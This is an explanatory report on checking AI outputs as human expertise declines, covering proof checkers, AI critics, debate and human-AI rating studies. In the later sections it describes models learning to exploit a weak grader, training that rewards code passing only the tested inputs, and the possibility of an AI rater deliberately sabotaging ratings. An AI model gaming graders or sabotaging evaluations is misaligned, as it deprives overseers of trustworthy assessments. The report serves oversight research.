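Auditors should be people who did not produce the labels, and they need testing too. If an auditor is right 95% of the time, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 90% will appear to be right only 86% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a developer who uses people to calibrate AI judges can correct for known human error rates, as long as the people's errors are independent of the judges' errors. An auditor who learned the job on the same software as the evaluators may share their mistakes. The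 evaluators will then look better than they are, and the correction will not reveal it.

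## Tests of independent evidence and AI-assisted evaluation

Developers can check some of the evaluators' judgements against independent evidence, such as a test run, a formal proof check, a laboratory result or a later outcome. This evidence does not depend on what any evaluator believes, so it can reveal mistakes that an auditor would miss because they share them. When a computer can produce the evidence quickly, developers use it directly as the reward. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Somebody still has to choose the check, and every check establishes something narrower than whether the answer is good.

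| Evidence | What it certifies | Usual wait | Expertise it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program test | The program worked on the inputs somebody tried | Seconds to hours | Choosing the inputs and knowing the right outputs |
| Formal proof check | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Minutes to days | Judging whether the statement says what was meant |
| Laboratory result | A measured effect under particular conditions | Hours to months | Choosing the measurement and interpreting it |
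| Later outcome | What happened after people followed the advice | Weeks to years | Separating the advice from other causes |

### Program tests, laboratory results and outcomes

If a program fails on 1% of possible inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss the fault is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 71% for 34 tests, the average number of official tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task, and falls to 5% at about 300 tests. Programmers can find faults with fewer tests by choosing the inputs most likely to cause failures, such as an empty file or a negative number, but they need experience to know which inputs those are. Training also rewards any program that passes the tests, even one that works only on the tested inputs. Careful review can miss faulty tests, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, which still contained some after three engineers had examined every problem.

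Laboratory results need more interpretation. If a chatbot recommends a normal dose of methotrexate to a patient with failing kidneys, a blood count can show that the drug is damaging bone marrow. A normal count the day after the first dose proves little, because the damage takes longer to appear. An evaluator who doesn't know this could record the bad advice as safe.

Later outcomes are closest to what people care about, but they are slow and noisy. Suppose a subtle error in a model's advice raises the rate of serious harm from 1% of patients to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would need to follow about 1,800 patients who received the advice and 1,800 similar patients who did not. The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the results came in. Outcomes are therefore better for building answer keys and testing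 evaluators than for supplying a reward during training.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics comes closest to having a complete check. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a proof, and a small part of the software, called the kernel, verifies every step. Lean has had bugs, including one that could have let the kernel accept a false proof. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

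A proof checker can verify proofs that are far too long for people to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

The kernel verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still judge whether that statement expresses what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of a statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because a, b and c can all be 0. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it could. An error that makes a statement too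 easy to prove, such as adding a condition that no number satisfies, is more dangerous because a worthless proof will pass.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such an error in a short statement, but longer ones can take a lot of reading. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, whose definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against ones that would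 make it too easy to prove.

### The 722 OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It had found the flaws in an internal audit, and a company representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

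About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence for proof checking, because the same error caused all three to fail. They therefore count as one case, and a manuscript chosen at random had about a 55% chance of lacking Lean code. A better argument is that a sign error that breaks a proof would also stop a faithful Lean version from compiling.

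By Xena's count, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42% and noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, nobody had done this for many of the papers, though Xena's author had no reason to expect failures.

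Formal checking also does not show which results deserve an expert's attention. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have let mathematicians spend more time on the theorems' meaning and importance, and less on finding sign errors.

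Expert time is scarce compared with the supply of proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Checking is usually fast too. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. But the largest proofs need unusual hardware to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

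### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A Lean proof can be correct even if the written proof it supposedly translates is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the result compiled.

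Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. In another place, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

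This matters for training if a developer rewards a written explanation because the accompanying code compiled. The model would then get full reward for text that nobody had checked, which is the part that students and most researchers will read. To reward good explanations, the developer still needs a person or system that can follow them.

### Written critiques

Most answers have no formal check, so someone has to find the flaws by reading. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. A non-expert would have had little chance of picking out the two good proofs, though models have improved a great deal since then.

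One remedy is to give evaluators an AI that points out problems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring language-model errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", mostly on tasks that did not involve code.

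The critic models sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone, with a lower false-alarm rate. This is a useful contribution, but it still requires a person who can tell real bugs from false ones. The models are long out of date, so the study is now most useful for showing how the person and the critic divided the work.

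*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured respondents' opinions of the reviews, which may not reflect how many errors the reviews caught.

A shared critique may also make evaluators' ratings more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny experiment in which four people rated a paper from the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings could easily cluster by chance, but anchoring on the critique would also produce this pattern, and a developer who measured only agreement would count the closer ratings as an improvement.

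### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can know less than the debaters. Experiments have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single turn of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this work that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

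An evaluator who has lost expertise is in that position, which makes debate more promising for them than for a specialist. But one debater must still be able to point to something the judge can verify. A layperson can look up a weekly dose in a drug reference, but might have to choose between two accounts of kidney function based on which sounds better.

Jain and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in which people checking whether a sentence was accurate saw two full AI analyses, one arguing that it was and one arguing that it was not. They did no better than people without help, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored both analyses. A longer debate, in which each side can answer the other, might work better.

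### Combining human and AI ratings

The debate was part of a larger Google DeepMind project. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, each with a reference label from high-quality raters, and built an AI that searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. They then had people recruited online judge the same sentences.

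The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked a cut-off that gave nearly the best result on this same set of sentences, so the 1.6-point gain is probably slightly too high.

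They then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Of nine kinds of help, only the search results with selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. This evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and left it about the same when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger, that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

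The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used the majority vote of raters who saw only evidence. Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement from 89.3%, because these raters worked in a later round and some had done the task before. In a further round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, and the combined system reached 90.3% using unaided raters. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full analysis with verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

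These raters were becoming more skilled. A developer whose evaluators were losing skill might see the opposite trend, with AI help appearing more valuable every year. The developer could mistake that trend for improvements in the tool.

### The newest human study

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, is less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, which covered facts, reasoning, bias, deception by AI models and unsafe actions by AI agents. The majority answer of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. At least one of the two was right on 78.0% of items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would gain almost 13 percentage points over Sonnet alone.

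The researchers tried two kinds of AI help for raters. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's three answers: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's three answers: items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
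| Gemini's subtasks: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's subtasks: items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the models' errors. The share of all items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. On detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatology physicians also did worse after reading the AI's answer when that answer was wrong, so years of training may not prevent this problem.

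Choosing between human and AI answers did not work well either. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, the best rule for choosing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Such a rule depends on confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time and Gemini's did so 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

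The study may exaggerate the problem. Shi and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the differences between conditions to the help itself. They selected tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%, so the AI was wrong more often than it would be in ordinary work. The assistants also had no web search, and on one factual test Sonnet's three answers lowered accuracy by 26 points. Raters in Jain and colleagues' study avoided this kind of harm when they saw search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. Evaluators seem to do better with sources than with AI answers, though neither study tested specialists.

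### Training on weaker supervision

A developer can also train a model on the judgements of a supervisor who knows less than the model does, and hope that it learns what the supervisor was aiming at without copying the errors. This can work if the model already knows the subject. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' experiment, a model reached 76.5% accuracy from labels that were mostly wrong. The approach is less likely to work if the supervisor's errors follow a pattern, because a capable model can learn the pattern too.

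Ye and Benton studied a related problem, in which experts can judge the work well but have time to judge only a small part of it. They used two language models on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research. A copy of each model provided the reward as a weak grader, and a stronger version of Claude stood in for the human expert.

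Training against the weak grader first raised the expert's scores and then, within a few hundred steps, lowered them, as the model learned to exploit the grader. The researchers therefore collected fresh written feedback from the expert at intervals, used it to improve the grader, and continued. They measured success as the performance gap recovered, a measure from Burns and colleagues (2024):

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

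The model reached the best score when it trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements.

| Source of the reward | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader alone | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with a rubric drawn from expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on expert feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

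For the stories, the whole gap was 39 points, so the weak grader alone gained about 3. Even that gain depended on the expert, because the researchers used the expert's scores to decide when to stop. The expert's written reasons also mattered, because a grader that learned only from the scores was much easier to exploit. Ordinary preference data doesn't include such reasons.

The reduction in expert judgements is impressive, but the same expert taught the grader and decided whether the method had succeeded. An expert who liked polished but flawed research plans would have given high scores to a model that learned to write them, and the method would have appeared to recover the whole gap. The experiment shows that developers may need far fewer expert judgements, but not that the method would work with less reliable ones.

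### Whether declining expertise still matters

Proof checking supports the view that declining expertise now matters less, but only for claims that somebody can state formally. The kernel is not a language model and did not learn from the same text, so there is no reason to expect it to share a model's misconceptions. For the Riemann hypothesis, it verified something that no human expert could have. Nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice, however, so the argument does not apply there.

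Google DeepMind's combined system also supports this view. If the raters had known so little that they guessed on all 280 uncertain sentences, overall accuracy would have fallen only from 89.3% to about 86%, because the AI judged most of the sentences.

The same figures also support the opposing view that developers need experts because AI checkers share the blind spots of the models they check. The AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. No person reviewed those sentences, so better raters would not have caught these errors.

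Adding a second AI would probably catch fewer errors than its accuracy suggests. In Shi and colleagues' study, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and a human panel. By the formula for panels, the two AIs are worth about 1.25 independent judges, and an AI with a human panel about 1.4. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found a similar overlap when AI models judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time, yet no AI judge matched the human labels on more than 74% of items. Some of those mismatches may be the humans' mistakes, but two judges who were each right 74% of the time and made errors independently would agree only about 62% of the time.

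Jain and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, in which case its accuracy on past tests would be a poor guide to its later accuracy. None of these experiments tested that possibility. Even without sabotage, shared errors are reason enough for people to check the AI's verdicts, both confident and doubtful. In a random sample of 100 of the AI's confident verdicts, Google DeepMind's raters would have had about eight errors to find, and their success would have depended on how much they knew.
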